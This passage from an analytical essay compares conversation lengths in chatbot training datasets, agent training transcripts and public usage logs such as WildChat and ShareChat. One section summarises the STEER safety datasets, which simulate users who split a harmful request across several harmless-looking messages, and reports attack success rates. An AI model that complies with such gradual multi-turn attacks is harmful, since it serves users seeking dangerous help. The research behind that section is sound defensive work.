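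Benchmark scores give developers little reason to correct this. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same Llama model on each dataset and tested it on 14 benchmarks. SmolTalk averaged 51.4 and Tulu 50.3, despite the large difference in conversation length, as one would expect when most of the benchmarks pose single, self-contained problems.

Preference training for the SmolLM2 models used even shorter text, with sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, compared with 8,192 in fine-tuning. The developers report that this did not harm the model's ability to handle 8,000 tokens, which matches Meta's finding for Llama 3. Fewer than four exchanges of the average length on Zheng and colleagues' site fit in 1,024 tokens.

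### Datasets built for longer dialogue

Some newer datasets were built to have more turns. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes 52,600 dialogues that mix text and images, 41.92% of which have five or more turns. Models wrote both sides after the opening question, and people judged the results.

At each turn, several models proposed ten follow-up questions, and the program kept one to three of them. It then collected more than ten answers to each question and kept two to four. Each round therefore multiplied the number of possible conversations by 2 to 12, so after five rounds a single opening question could lead to between 32 and about 249,000 paths. Chen and colleagues pruned these heavily, and the final dataset has between three and four dialogues per opening question. These dialogues can share their early turns, so the dataset contains fewer separate long conversations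 than the total suggests.

Annotators rated each turn and then the whole conversation, including whether the model kept track of context and completed the task. When Chen and colleagues had language models make the same judgments, the models agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. This limits their use as cheap substitutes for human judges, who find long dialogues slow to read. However, judge models trained on more turns became better at predicting people's preferences later in the conversation.

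Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, go further with STEER, a group of datasets for training models to handle harmful requests about images. Here a turn is a full exchange:

| STEER dataset | Dialogues | 1–2 turns | 3–4 turns | 5–6 turns | 7–10 turns | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12,934 | 4.1% | 8.6% | 39.7% | 47.6% | 6.23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 24.2% | 75.4% | 7.28 |

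Long dialogues are the norm in STEER, unlike in most datasets, because Hu and colleagues had a model expand single questions from existing datasets into dialogues of up to ten turns. They wanted to train against users who spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. The lengths therefore reflect this kind of attack, not how long ordinary people talk to chatbots. STEER fills in the range between five and ten turns, but it has no dialogues longer than ten.

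Hu and colleagues trained a small image-and-text model on either single-turn or multi-turn data and tested it on multi-turn attacks. Its average safety score started at 12.6. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on single-turn data raised it to 17.1, and the same two steps on multi-turn data raised it to 55.5. Some of this gain may come from the similarity between the training and test dialogues, which Hu and colleagues built in much the same way.

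Results on a separate benchmark, SafeMT, were less favourable. The training reduced the share of successful attacks from 26% to 6% in two-turn dialogues, but only from 34% to 21% in eight-turn dialogues. The trained model was safer at every length tested, but its advantage shrank as dialogues got longer, even though most of its reinforcement learning used dialogues of seven turns or more.

### What simulated users leave out

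Magpie, InterMT and STEER use simulated users, which are language models that write the human side of a conversation. They make extra turns cheap and don't tire as paid raters do. In STEER's reinforcement learning stage, the simulated user is a second model, called the tutor, which scores each reply from the model in training and adapts its next attack to that reply. Hu and colleagues found that the safety score fell from 55.6 to 51.1 without this adaptation. Leaving out the earlier fine-tuning on generated dialogues lowered the score much more, to 24.5.

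For fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues kept a dialogue only if every reply passed a safety threshold and the replies were helpful on average, so a model trained on these dialogues learns to reply late in conversations that have gone well. In reinforcement learning, later turns react to the model's own replies, including its mistakes, so the model can also learn what to do after a bad answer. The reward combined the dialogue's average score with the score of its worst turn, so one serious failure still lowered the reward noticeably when the other nine replies were good.

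Simulated users still reproduce real ones poorly. In the customer-service comparison described earlier, no simulated chat ran as long as the longest real ones, and the simulated messages were much wordier. Training on such data gives a model little practice with users who send very short messages and expect it to remember the earlier conversation.

Real users also write less clearly. Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to rate the user input in each dataset's multi-turn samples. It rated 26.5% of Tulu's as poor or very poor, compared with about 11.5% of SmolTalk's. Tulu's multi-turn samples probably come largely from people, through WildChat and OpenAssistant, while most of SmolTalk's come from the Magpie template. The two datasets also cover different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive. But filtering out vague or badly written messages would remove some of what makes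 real conversations hard to follow.

For long conversations, the most important difference between simulated and real users is probably that simulated users have no life outside the chat. Magpie's simulated user and InterMT's follow-up questions both continue from the previous answer. A real user may try the advice, find that it failed and return the next day with new information, or come back upset about something that happened at work. Designers could write such events into a simulation, but they would have to know which ones matter.

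Checks by human readers may not catch these gaps. Hu and colleagues asked three people whether sampled STEER dialogues looked like plausible real conversations and reported 91% agreement for the fine-tuning data. Their formula counts any unanimous answer as agreement, including when all three people call a dialogue implausible, so the share of dialogues they found realistic could be much lower than 91%.

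## Agent training and agent sessions: many steps, few human messages

The datasets described so far contain very few conversations of more than ten turns. But since 2025, developers have also trained models on tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps with tools, producing transcripts as long as almost any conversation. If this training also prepares a model for very long conversations with one person, the lack of long chats in the datasets matters much less.

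### An agent transcript, step by step

An agent is a language model with tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs commands. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a calendar app that shows the wrong day. The model replies with a command that searches the code for date functions. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the transcript. The model then receives the whole transcript and issues its next command, perhaps to open a file. It edits the file, runs the tests, gets an error message and edits again, continuing in this way until it writes a closing message to the user.

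Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, write the transcript after t steps as:

h(t) = (s, u, z₁, …, z_t), where each z is a pair (a, o)

Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's instruction, a is the model's output and o is the tool's result. The user's instruction appears only once, however large t becomes, so a 200-step task can contain 200 model outputs and a single human message. That makes it one turn, although many agent papers call each step a turn.

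In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program scores the outcome, for instance by running tests on the finished code. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a common method. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts get +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training makes the outputs in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The score covers the whole attempt, so training also reinforces a pointless search that was part of a successful attempt.

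Models usually learn from example transcripts first. *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, notes that ordinary text contains few of these. Developers therefore generate them. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) says that agent training still depends heavily on starting examples that people wrote by hand or filtered strictly. Z.ai left the mistakes in GLM-5's examples but did not train the model to reproduce them, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. Chat data may give less practice at recovering from errors, because raters' conversation histories probably contain the better reply at each point.

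### How long the training transcripts are

In a November 2025 post reproduced by TestingCatalog, a website about new AI products, Moonshot said its Kimi K2 Thinking model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. This claim is about the finished model, and developers seldom publish how many steps their training transcripts contain.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports measured lengths for a research model trained in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The model's 259,200 training transcripts averaged 42.5 outputs and about 13,400 tokens, including the prompt. Only 0.18% reached the limit of 32,000 response tokens. The model produced about 11 million outputs in total, while Llama 2's preference data contains 1.4 million comparisons. The model's outputs are much less varied than one would expect from so large a total, because it made 32 attempts at every task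 in each round of training.

Company reports more often give the length of the text sequences used in training, which developers increase in stages. *GLM-5*, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, give these lengths:

| Model | Sequence lengths in successive stages, in tokens |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 32,000, then 128,000, then 200,000 |
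| K2-Horizon (largest model) | 8,000, then 32,000, then 128,000, then 512,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4,000, then 16,000, then 64,000, then 1 million |

The stages with the longest sequences can be a small part of training. GLM-5's 200,000-token stage used 50 billion tokens, enough for roughly 250,000 full-length sequences but only about 3% of the total for the three stages in the table. Long documents and generated agent transcripts made up a larger share of the data in the later stages. DeepSeek built software for reinforcement learning on million-token sequences. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports a million-token training context for Moonshot's later model, which was trained on agent tasks in 51 million isolated virtual machines.

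The longest attempts can be excluded from reinforcement learning. Z.ai updates GLM-5 while the model is still working on tasks, so a slow attempt may begin under one version of the model and end several versions later. Z.ai discards an attempt if the oldest version used in it is too far out of date, which is most likely for very long attempts. Restarting interrupted attempts would also favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token and continuing from the point of interruption.

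Successful attempts also tend to end early. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on tasks in desktop software, with a 300-step limit. The model had completed 17.0% of the tasks by step 25 and 34.3% by step 100. It completed only 13 more tasks after that, and none after step 200. If attempts in training follow the same pattern, most transcripts that pass 200 steps end in failure, and the model has few successful late steps to learn from. In the AppWorld experiment, transcripts became shorter over training.

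Developers also have a practical reason to avoid very long chains of steps, because each step has to wait for the one before. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training a model to divide work among several agents that run at the same time. This can spread a large task over several shorter transcripts.

### Training across compaction

Some training now continues after the context window is full. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the company's first model trained to work across several context windows, using compaction to carry a task from one to the next. OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task. It also says the model worked for more than 24 hours on some tasks in internal tests, but The Decoder pointed out that the company gave no details of those tasks.

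Li and colleagues explain how such training can work. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in the window, the software prompts the model to summarise its work. The model then continues from a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and usually the two most recent steps. It can do this up to three times, so a 64,000-token window can handle up to about 256,000 tokens of work. Z.ai used the method to train GLM-5.2.

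The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the work. If an attempt fails because a summary left out an important file name, training makes that summary less likely. Using the same coding model throughout, Li and colleagues found that the success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote the summaries.

Each summary divides the transcript into segments, and the training software processes these separately. Without a correction, it would treat every segment as if the task had ended there, and give early actions too much credit for the result. Li and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of the final reward according to how many tokens the model wrote afterwards:

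weight of the final reward = λ^(tokens written afterwards), where λ = 1 − 1/(1.5 × l)

If l counts all the tokens the model writes in an attempt, the weight for the first token is about e^(−2/3), or 51%, whether the attempt has 10,000 tokens or 200,000. An early decision can therefore receive substantial credit or blame for a result hundreds of steps later. Reinforcement learning for Meta's AI characters, by contrast, optimised one reply at a time.

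### How long people let agents work

Most real agent use is much shorter than the longest training transcripts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

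Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so almost all the growth was in the longest turns. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements contributed to it, along with better models. Time is only a rough measure of a transcript's length, because a faster model can take more steps in the same time.

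Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also counted steps, in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to an average of about 10 actions, sometimes more than 100. At those rates, a session has about 40 actions, close to the average in the AppWorld training data, but four human messages instead of one.

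Each message typically led to five actions and 600 words of output when the user appeared to be a novice at the task, and to 12 actions and 3,200 words when the user appeared to be an expert. The study left out automated runs, which involve no person but make up a substantial share of use and may include many of the longest transcripts. The typical figure of four turns also doesn't show how many sessions have 50 or 100 human messages.

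People seldom interrupt the agent. In Anthropic's earlier study, new users did so in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), while only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

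Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. If this trend continues, better agents will produce long transcripts with even fewer human messages.

### A 200-step task and a 200-turn conversation

A long coding task and a long personal conversation can contain similar amounts of text but differ in almost every other way:

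| | 200-step coding task | 200-turn personal conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | about 54,000, often more | about 57,000 |
| Human messages | one in the basic training format, about 20 at Claude Code's average rate | 200 |
| Who steers the topic | the user sets the goal and the model chooses most of the steps | mostly the user, who can change the subject at any time |
| Can success be checked? | often, by running tests | seldom, and there may be no agreed goal |

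The token estimate for the conversation uses the LMSYS-Chat-1M average of 284 tokens per exchange, and the estimate for the coding task uses the AppWorld average of about 258 tokens per step, plus the prompt. Real coding tasks are often longer because they involve source files and error messages. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the model filled most of a 64,000-token window about once per task on average. The size of the two estimated transcripts is no longer unusual, since either would fit easily within the sequence lengths that developers now use in training.

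The human messages differ much more. At the LMSYS-Chat-1M average, the user would write about 13,900 tokens over 200 turns, and each message could bring new facts, a change of mood or a reaction to the last reply. In the coding task, nearly everything after the instruction comes from the model or its tools. A failed test can also alert the model to a mistake, while a user may accept the same kind of mistake and build on it for the next hundred turns.

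People keep some control of coding sessions too. In Anthropic's later study, they made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the decisions on how to do the work. A coding session usually concerns one project, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might discuss a job application, a quarrel and a short story in the same thread, with no point at which the task is complete.

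Success is easier to check in coding, but it is less clear in real sessions than in training tasks. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if a model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code. People in software-related jobs met that standard in about 30% of their sessions.

Developers can also train on goals that no test can check. DeepSeek has a model grade answers against written criteria. Z.ai includes "emotional intelligence" among GLM-5's training goals and scores general replies with a mixture of rules and reward models. These methods could score a whole personal conversation, but the score would be a model's estimate of how well it went. Z.ai describes these goals in terms of the quality of responses, which doesn't show whether a 200-turn conversation was good for the user.

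### Does agent training prepare a model for long conversations?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on long agent tasks and then tested it in personal conversations of similar length. Evidence on transfer between other kinds of long text suggests that some skills carry over, but that a change of format can remove much of the benefit.

The best evidence for transfer comes from *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), which describes training a small agent model to reason over long texts. The training raised the model's score by 4.8 points on GAIA and 7.0 points on BrowseComp, two agent benchmarks that involve web searches. Learning to find and combine facts from a long text apparently helped with agent tasks too. A long conversation also requires a model to find things the user mentioned much earlier, so agent training may well help with recall in conversations.

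Li and colleagues' results show how limited transfer can be even when the tasks stay the same. They trained versions of one model with and without compaction, then tested each version both ways on 200 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The uncompacted runs had a 160,000-token window:

| Training | Solved without compaction | Solved with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.5% | 59.8% |
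| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with compaction | 61.8% | 66.4% |

Each version did best in the format it had trained on. Training with compaction added 6.6 points in tests with compaction but only 2.3 in tests without it. These differences are uncertain, since some results varied by two or three points between runs. A smaller model showed a sharper contrast. Training without compaction raised its score from 47.3% to 52.5% in tests without compaction, but lowered it from 50.5% to 48.2% in tests with compaction. Moving from coding to personal conversation changes much more than how the history is stored.

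*K2-Horizon* reports a similar problem with unfamiliar formats. After reinforcement learning, the largest model still had trouble with some harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and needed further fine-tuning on examples. Extensive training on long tasks also made the smaller models prone to repetitive loops, so the developers added a short round of preference training to correct this.

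A model may not need to use a long history to succeed at long agent tasks. Z.ai found that GLM-5's accuracy fell substantially in very long contexts, for instance beyond 100,000 tokens. On BrowseComp, keeping only the five most recent tool results raised its score from 55.3% to 62.0%. The score reached 75.9% when the software also deleted the entire tool history whenever the context passed 32,000 tokens. Unlike a search agent, which can reopen a web page, a chatbot cannot recover a user's message once it has been deleted.

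Some models also receive different histories in agent sessions and ordinary conversations. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the model keeps all its earlier reasoning in conversations with tools, even after new user messages. In ordinary conversations, the software deletes the reasoning from previous turns when the next message arrives. At turn 200 of a personal conversation, the model has its earlier replies but not the reasoning behind them, so any practice at building on earlier reasoning is of little use.

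Developers' choices suggest that they do not rely on transfer alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists mathematics, research and medicine among the areas of the model's agent training, but OpenAI recommended the model only for agentic coding and described the ordinary GPT-5.1 as its general-purpose model. This is weak evidence, because the recommendation could reflect the model's style or OpenAI's product plans.

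Z.ai trained GLM-5 on long dialogue separately. It added a small amount of data modelled on MRCR, an OpenAI test in which a model has to find a particular earlier reply in a long generated conversation. It also selected role-play examples partly for consistency over long dialogues. Z.ai does not report how many turns the dialogues had.

Simulated users could bring agent training closer to conversation. K2-Horizon's developers used them as a reinforcement learning environment, alongside search engines and isolated computers. A model trained this way has to respond to new messages while it works, as it would with a person. But a verifier still scores the outcome, so the simulated user needs a request that the model can complete, and many people who talk to a chatbot every evening don't have one.

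## Public usage logs: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat

WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat are large public logs of conversations that people held with chatbots for their own purposes. The lengths of these conversations can be compared with those in training data. In two of the logs, most conversations consist of one question and one answer. All three also contain much longer conversations, but how many depends partly on how researchers collected the log.

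### How researchers gathered the conversations

WildChat comes from chatbots hosted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, says it deployed two of them, one using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors got free access in return for agreeing to share their conversations. The first large release, in 2024, had a million conversations. A later one runs to the end of July 2025 and adds conversations with newer OpenAI models.

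WildChat's developers had to join separate turns into conversations. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M*, they matched turns by request header, the details a browser sends with each message, such as its version, the operating system and the languages it accepts. Every turn in a WildChat conversation therefore has the same header. If the header changed partway through a conversation, for instance because the browser had updated, the log would probably show two conversations instead of one.

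LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website that Zheng and colleagues ran from April to August 2023. The site began as a demonstration of Vicuna, an open model, and grew to include Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models. People could talk to one model, to two anonymous ones or to two of their choice. They had to accept terms of use that let the researchers publish their conversations. Vicuna was the default model, and its 13-billion-parameter version alone accounts for 49% of the log.

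Zheng and colleagues say most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Someone testing a model may need only one question to form an opinion. In a separate set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with votes on the better model, the mean length is 1.2 turns.

*ShareChat* collects conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude turned into public web pages. It searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for addresses in the format these chatbots use for shared conversations, then used a program to open each page and copy the conversation. The dataset therefore includes only conversations that users chose to publish and whose links reached the archive. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations and Claude for less than 1%.

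The table adds ThoughtTrace, the sample of recruited participants that Jin and colleagues collected, with its messages converted to whole turns:

| Log | Conversations | Period | Mean turns | Median turns | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first large release | 1 million | from April 2023 | 2.54 | 1 | 120 turns in an early version |
| WildChat, later release | 3.2 million | April 2023 to July 2025 | 1.61 | 1 | no published figure |
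| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | April to August 2023 | 2.0 | 1 | no published figure |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 | 4.62 | 2 | hundreds of turns |
| ThoughtTrace | 2,155 | 2026 | 4.0 | 4 | held down by a ten-minute limit per task |

The order changes if length is measured in tokens instead of turns. *ShareChat* gives average token counts per message, which work out at about 580 tokens per conversation for LMSYS-Chat-1M, 4,100 for the later WildChat release and 5,800 for ShareChat. WildChat has the fewest turns of the three, but its conversations contain seven times as much text as those in LMSYS-Chat-1M because its user messages average almost 2,000 tokens, compared with 70. Users pasting in documents could explain this, as could programs that send long prompts automatically.

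### Why WildChat has three different averages

Papers give WildChat's mean conversation length as 1.61, 2.54 or 3.3. The highest figure comes from Biswas and Lin, who kept only English conversations from the United States. They also counted only replies that the user answered, which excludes one-turn conversations and the last reply of every other conversation.

The size of this effect is easiest to see in LMSYS-Chat-1M, for which Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, give the necessary counts. The English part has 777,453 conversations and 1,498,473 turns, a mean of 1.93. Only 236,767 of the conversations, or 30%, reach a second turn. These contain 721,020 replies that the user answered, which is 3.05 per conversation. The same log therefore has a mean of 1.93 or 3.05, depending on what one counts. The two are related by a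 simple formula:

mean turns = 1 + S(2) × mean answered replies

S(2) is the share of conversations that reach a second turn, and the last term is an average over those conversations only. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, this gives 1 + 0.305 × 3.05 = 1.93. If Biswas and Lin's 3.3 applied to the whole of the later WildChat release, its mean of 1.61 would imply that about 18% of conversations reach a second turn. This estimate is rough because Americans writing in English may behave differently from other users.

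The fall from 2.54 to 1.61 has other causes, including a filter for toxic content. The *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M* explains that the full collection behind the later release has 4.74 million conversations, but the public version leaves out 1.54 million of them because automatic moderation tools flagged at least one message as toxic. Long conversations have more messages that could trigger a flag. If flags fell at random on one turn in 20, the filter would keep 95% of one-turn conversations, 36% of those with twenty turns and 8% of those with fifty. Real flags cluster in certain conversations, so a long conversation about tax or gardening is more likely to be kept than these figures suggest, while a long violent role-play is almost certain to be removed.

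The filter could account for the whole fall. The full collection would have kept its mean of 2.54 turns if the removed conversations averaged about 4.5, nearly three times as many as those that stayed. But the traffic itself also seems to have changed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge spikes in the number of daily conversations and addresses late in the log. It treats much of this activity as non-conversational and uses only data from before September 2024.

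The list of models in the later release supports the same conclusion. About 914,000 of its conversations are with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which WildChat offered first. If those still averaged 2.54 turns, the other 2.3 million would average only 1.24. If the filter had lowered the average for the older models to 2.0, the newer ones would average 1.46. In either case, people or programs using the newer models usually stopped after the first answer.

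Some of WildChat's one-turn conversations are also pieces of longer work. In the first 25 minutes of the log, in April 2023, someone requested seven articles for a Morocco guidebook, on topics such as trams, buses and the airport. Each request was a separate conversation with nearly the same wording. The same 25 minutes include six one-turn conversations that each contain a copy of the standing instructions for an early agent program. Such a program can work for hours without producing a long conversation in the log.

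LMSYS-Chat-1M has similar traffic. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in batches, and left them in the dataset. Zeng and colleagues later removed duplicate opening messages from the English part, which cut the number of openings by more than a third. Nobody appears to have published the mean length without the duplicates, but if most of them come from one-turn tests, the mean would be higher than 1.93 turns.

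Average length also rises when researchers select conversations by what the user does in them. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) looks for conversations in which users comment on the answers they got, for example by pointing out a mistake. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, these conversations average 5.5 turns. Feedback can't come before the second turn, so the selection excludes all one-turn conversations. Users also have more chances to give feedback in longer conversations.

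### Large differences within ShareChat

ShareChat's mean of 4.62 combines products that people use in very different ways. The full dataset gives turns, while Biswas and Lin give answered replies for the English conversations. With the formula above, the two sets of means yield an estimate of how many conversations reach a second turn:

| Product | Mean turns | Median turns | Mean answered replies | Median answered replies | Estimated share reaching turn 2 |
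|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.28 | 2 | 7.5 | 3 | 57% |
| Gemini | 4.92 | 1 | 11.2 | 3 | 35% |
| Grok | 3.69 | 1 | 6.2 | 3 | 43% |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 26% |

The estimates combine figures for all languages with figures for English alone, but they agree with the medians. ChatGPT is the only product in the table where, by these estimates, more than half of conversations reach a second turn, and the only one with a median of 2. Claude is missing because Biswas and Lin could not process its pages in the same way. In the full dataset, its 946 conversations have a mean of 4.49 turns and a median of 2.

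Shared Gemini conversations are an extreme case. About two-thirds end after one exchange, but those that continue contain an average of 11.2 answered replies. Half of the continued conversations have three or fewer, so the other half must average at least 19. If people were equally likely to stop after every reply, a mean of 11.2 would go with a median of 8. The actual median is 3, so most continued conversations end sooner than that, while a few are very long. ShareChat has only 7,402 Gemini conversations, so a small number with hundreds of turns could account for much of the mean.

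Perplexity is a search engine that answers in sentences, so people mostly look something up and leave, even when the result is good enough to share. If a model is trained or tested on all of ShareChat, nearly all the long conversations will come from the other products, mainly ChatGPT, which supplies 82% of the turns.

### How many conversations reach turn 5, 10, 20 or 50

None of the published studies of the three logs appears to report how many conversations reach these turns, or what share of all turns comes after the tenth. Researchers could easily count both, since the data are available to them. For the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the totals from Zeng and colleagues are enough for an estimate, because they determine both the mean conversation length and the share of conversations that reach turn 2.

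The remaining uncertainty is about how the later turns are distributed. Suppose first that a conversation which has reached turn 2 has the same 33% chance of ending after each further turn. This is the geometric distribution again, applied only to the conversations that continue. Alternatively, suppose that a conversation becomes less likely to end the longer it has lasted, because the people still there are deep in a project or a story. A power law describes this:

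S(k) = 0.305 × (k − 1)^(−1.41)

The exponent of −1.41 gives the correct mean. The last column of the table shows the highest value possible for the given totals under any distribution. Each of these values would require an extreme arrangement of the turns, and no single arrangement could produce them all.

| | Geometric | Power law | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach turn 5 | 9.2% | 4.3% | 20.8% |
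| Reach turn 10 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Reach turn 20 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Reach turn 50 | practically none | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Share of all turns after the tenth | 1.3% | 15% | 32% |

Both shapes put a little over 1% of conversations at turn 10, or roughly 10,000 of the 777,453. The geometric calculation also gives about 1% for the later WildChat release. The published totals are little help beyond that point. LMSYS-Chat-1M could contain about a thousand English conversations of fifty turns or more, or none. The share of turns after the tenth could be 1% or 15%, a large difference for a developer who wants to know how much of a model's use happens that late in a conversation.

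ShareGPT, an older collection, comes from a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, much like the links in ShareChat. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) gives message counts for 87,957 of these conversations. When messages are converted to turns, about 72% of the conversations reach a second turn, 57% reach a third, and roughly one in three reaches a sixth. Some have more than 700 messages, or about 350 turns. The first six turns alone imply a mean of at least 3.3, and later turns would raise it, so the mean of 3.51 that *ShareChat* lists for ShareGPT probably comes from a different version of the data.

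The ShareGPT study left the longest conversations out of its length chart as outliers. This is reasonable for keeping a chart readable, but similar choices elsewhere leave long conversations poorly described. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a study of the companion app Chai, averaged only over conversations of up to 100 messages, although 1.2% of conversations on the app passed 500.

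The maximum conversation lengths are also unclear. The longest conversation in an early version of WildChat, which covers April to November 2023 and excludes flagged conversations, has 120 turns. *ShareChat* mentions outliers "extending into the hundreds of turns" but gives no maximum. LMSYS-Chat-1M seems to have no published maximum.

### What the long conversations are about

No published analysis sorts the topics in these logs by conversation length. There are several hints, and the best of them concern fiction.

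*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) finds that requests for stories make up 10.8% of the WildChat prompts it classifies. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) counts 195,271 English WildChat conversations that involve fiction, including role-play and erotica. Two percent of the users in that group produced more than 80% of the conversations. This figure counts conversations per user, so it doesn't show whether these users also account for many of the long threads. They plausibly do, because a story can always have another chapter, but they might equally well start a new thread for every scene, as the user who wrote the Morocco guidebook did for every article.

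*The Garden of Forking Prompts* classifies 43.5% of the story prompts as explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat prompts overall. If fiction does supply many of the long threads, the toxicity filter would leave the public release without a large part of the conversations needed to study them. The full version is available only to researchers who apply for it.

In ShareChat, requests for information make up 34% of user messages to ChatGPT, 38% for Gemini, 43% for Grok and 63% for Perplexity. The mean number of turns per conversation falls in the same order, from 5.28 to 1.41. This fits the idea that people finish quickly when they only want a fact, and that long conversations are more often about writing, technical problems or personal matters. But four products are very few to base this conclusion on, and they differ in many other ways.

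A long conversation may cover several unrelated subjects. The ShareGPT study suggests that people with more than 700 messages in a conversation never started a new chat when they finished a topic. If so, the model at turn 300 would have to process a lot of earlier text unrelated to the latest question.

To see how tone changes during a conversation, Zeng and colleagues used word lists to search the English LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations for profanity, insults, threats and hate directed at the model. Among conversations with at least twelve turns, the share of user messages that matched rose from 0.53% at turn 2 to 1.25% at turn 12. They followed the same conversations from turn to turn, so the rise does not come from calmer users leaving early. It may reflect growing frustration. But the word lists produce many false matches. When a language model checked a sample, it accepted 49% of the threats,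 30% of the insults and 12% of the profanity. After turn 12 the figures became too noisy to interpret.

### ThoughtTrace: the same question with recruited users

Single-exchange conversations make up over 60% of WildChat and over 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, but they are much less common in Jin and colleagues' ThoughtTrace, where the most common lengths are three and four exchanges. Jin and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a service that finds people for studies. Participants passed a short quiz on how to use the site, then did two ten-minute tasks with one of 20 models, including several that were current at the start of 2026.

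The difference could mean that people with a real task and a good model usually want more than one answer, and that the other logs contain too many visitors who were just looking around. The recruits' messages partly support this. In ThoughtTrace, about three-quarters of follow-up messages extend or build on the earlier task, and about one in six ask for something completely new. Only 3% of all user messages try to repeat or revise a request, so the extra turns do not come from repeated model failures.

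The study's design may also have encouraged people to continue. While they chatted, participants wrote private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Someone who has just noted that an answer was too general can easily turn that note into the next message. Participants had also set aside time for the study and may have felt that a single question was too little. However, writing notes took up some of the ten minutes.

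ThoughtTrace therefore gives some idea of how an ordinary short task develops when the user is paying attention. It doesn't cover threads that last for days. Its participants are younger than the general population and more likely to have a degree, which Jin and colleagues say is also true of frequent AI users.

### Which conversations the logs miss

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts over 2.6 million users in the full WildChat collection, nearly 95% of whom have a single conversation. Only 837 have at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The true number of regular users is probably higher, because a "user" here is an internet address. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that a person who uses WildChat at home, in a coffee shop and at the library counts as several people.

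Regular users of WildChat do not seem to have especially long conversations either. The same paper, *Bowling with ChatGPT*, compares 300 of them with people in InVivoGPT, another collection of ChatGPT conversations. The InVivoGPT users average six turns per conversation, nearly twice as many as the WildChat users. People who can keep a project in a commercial chatbot account for months have little reason to move it to a free research service that publishes everything they write. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore probably understate how common long conversations are, and more data from the same websites would not correct this. Ai2 also expects most WildChat users to be developers or others who work in IT, since they are the people who visit Hugging Face.

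Visitors to both sites had agreed to have their conversations published. *Bowling with ChatGPT* and *ShareChat* both warn that people may behave differently when they know this. The large amount of erotica in WildChat suggests that many users did not worry about it, perhaps because they were anonymous. The effect is likely to be stronger when people have to give details that could identify them, as they would if they talked every evening about a marriage or an illness. Those conversations could also become very long.

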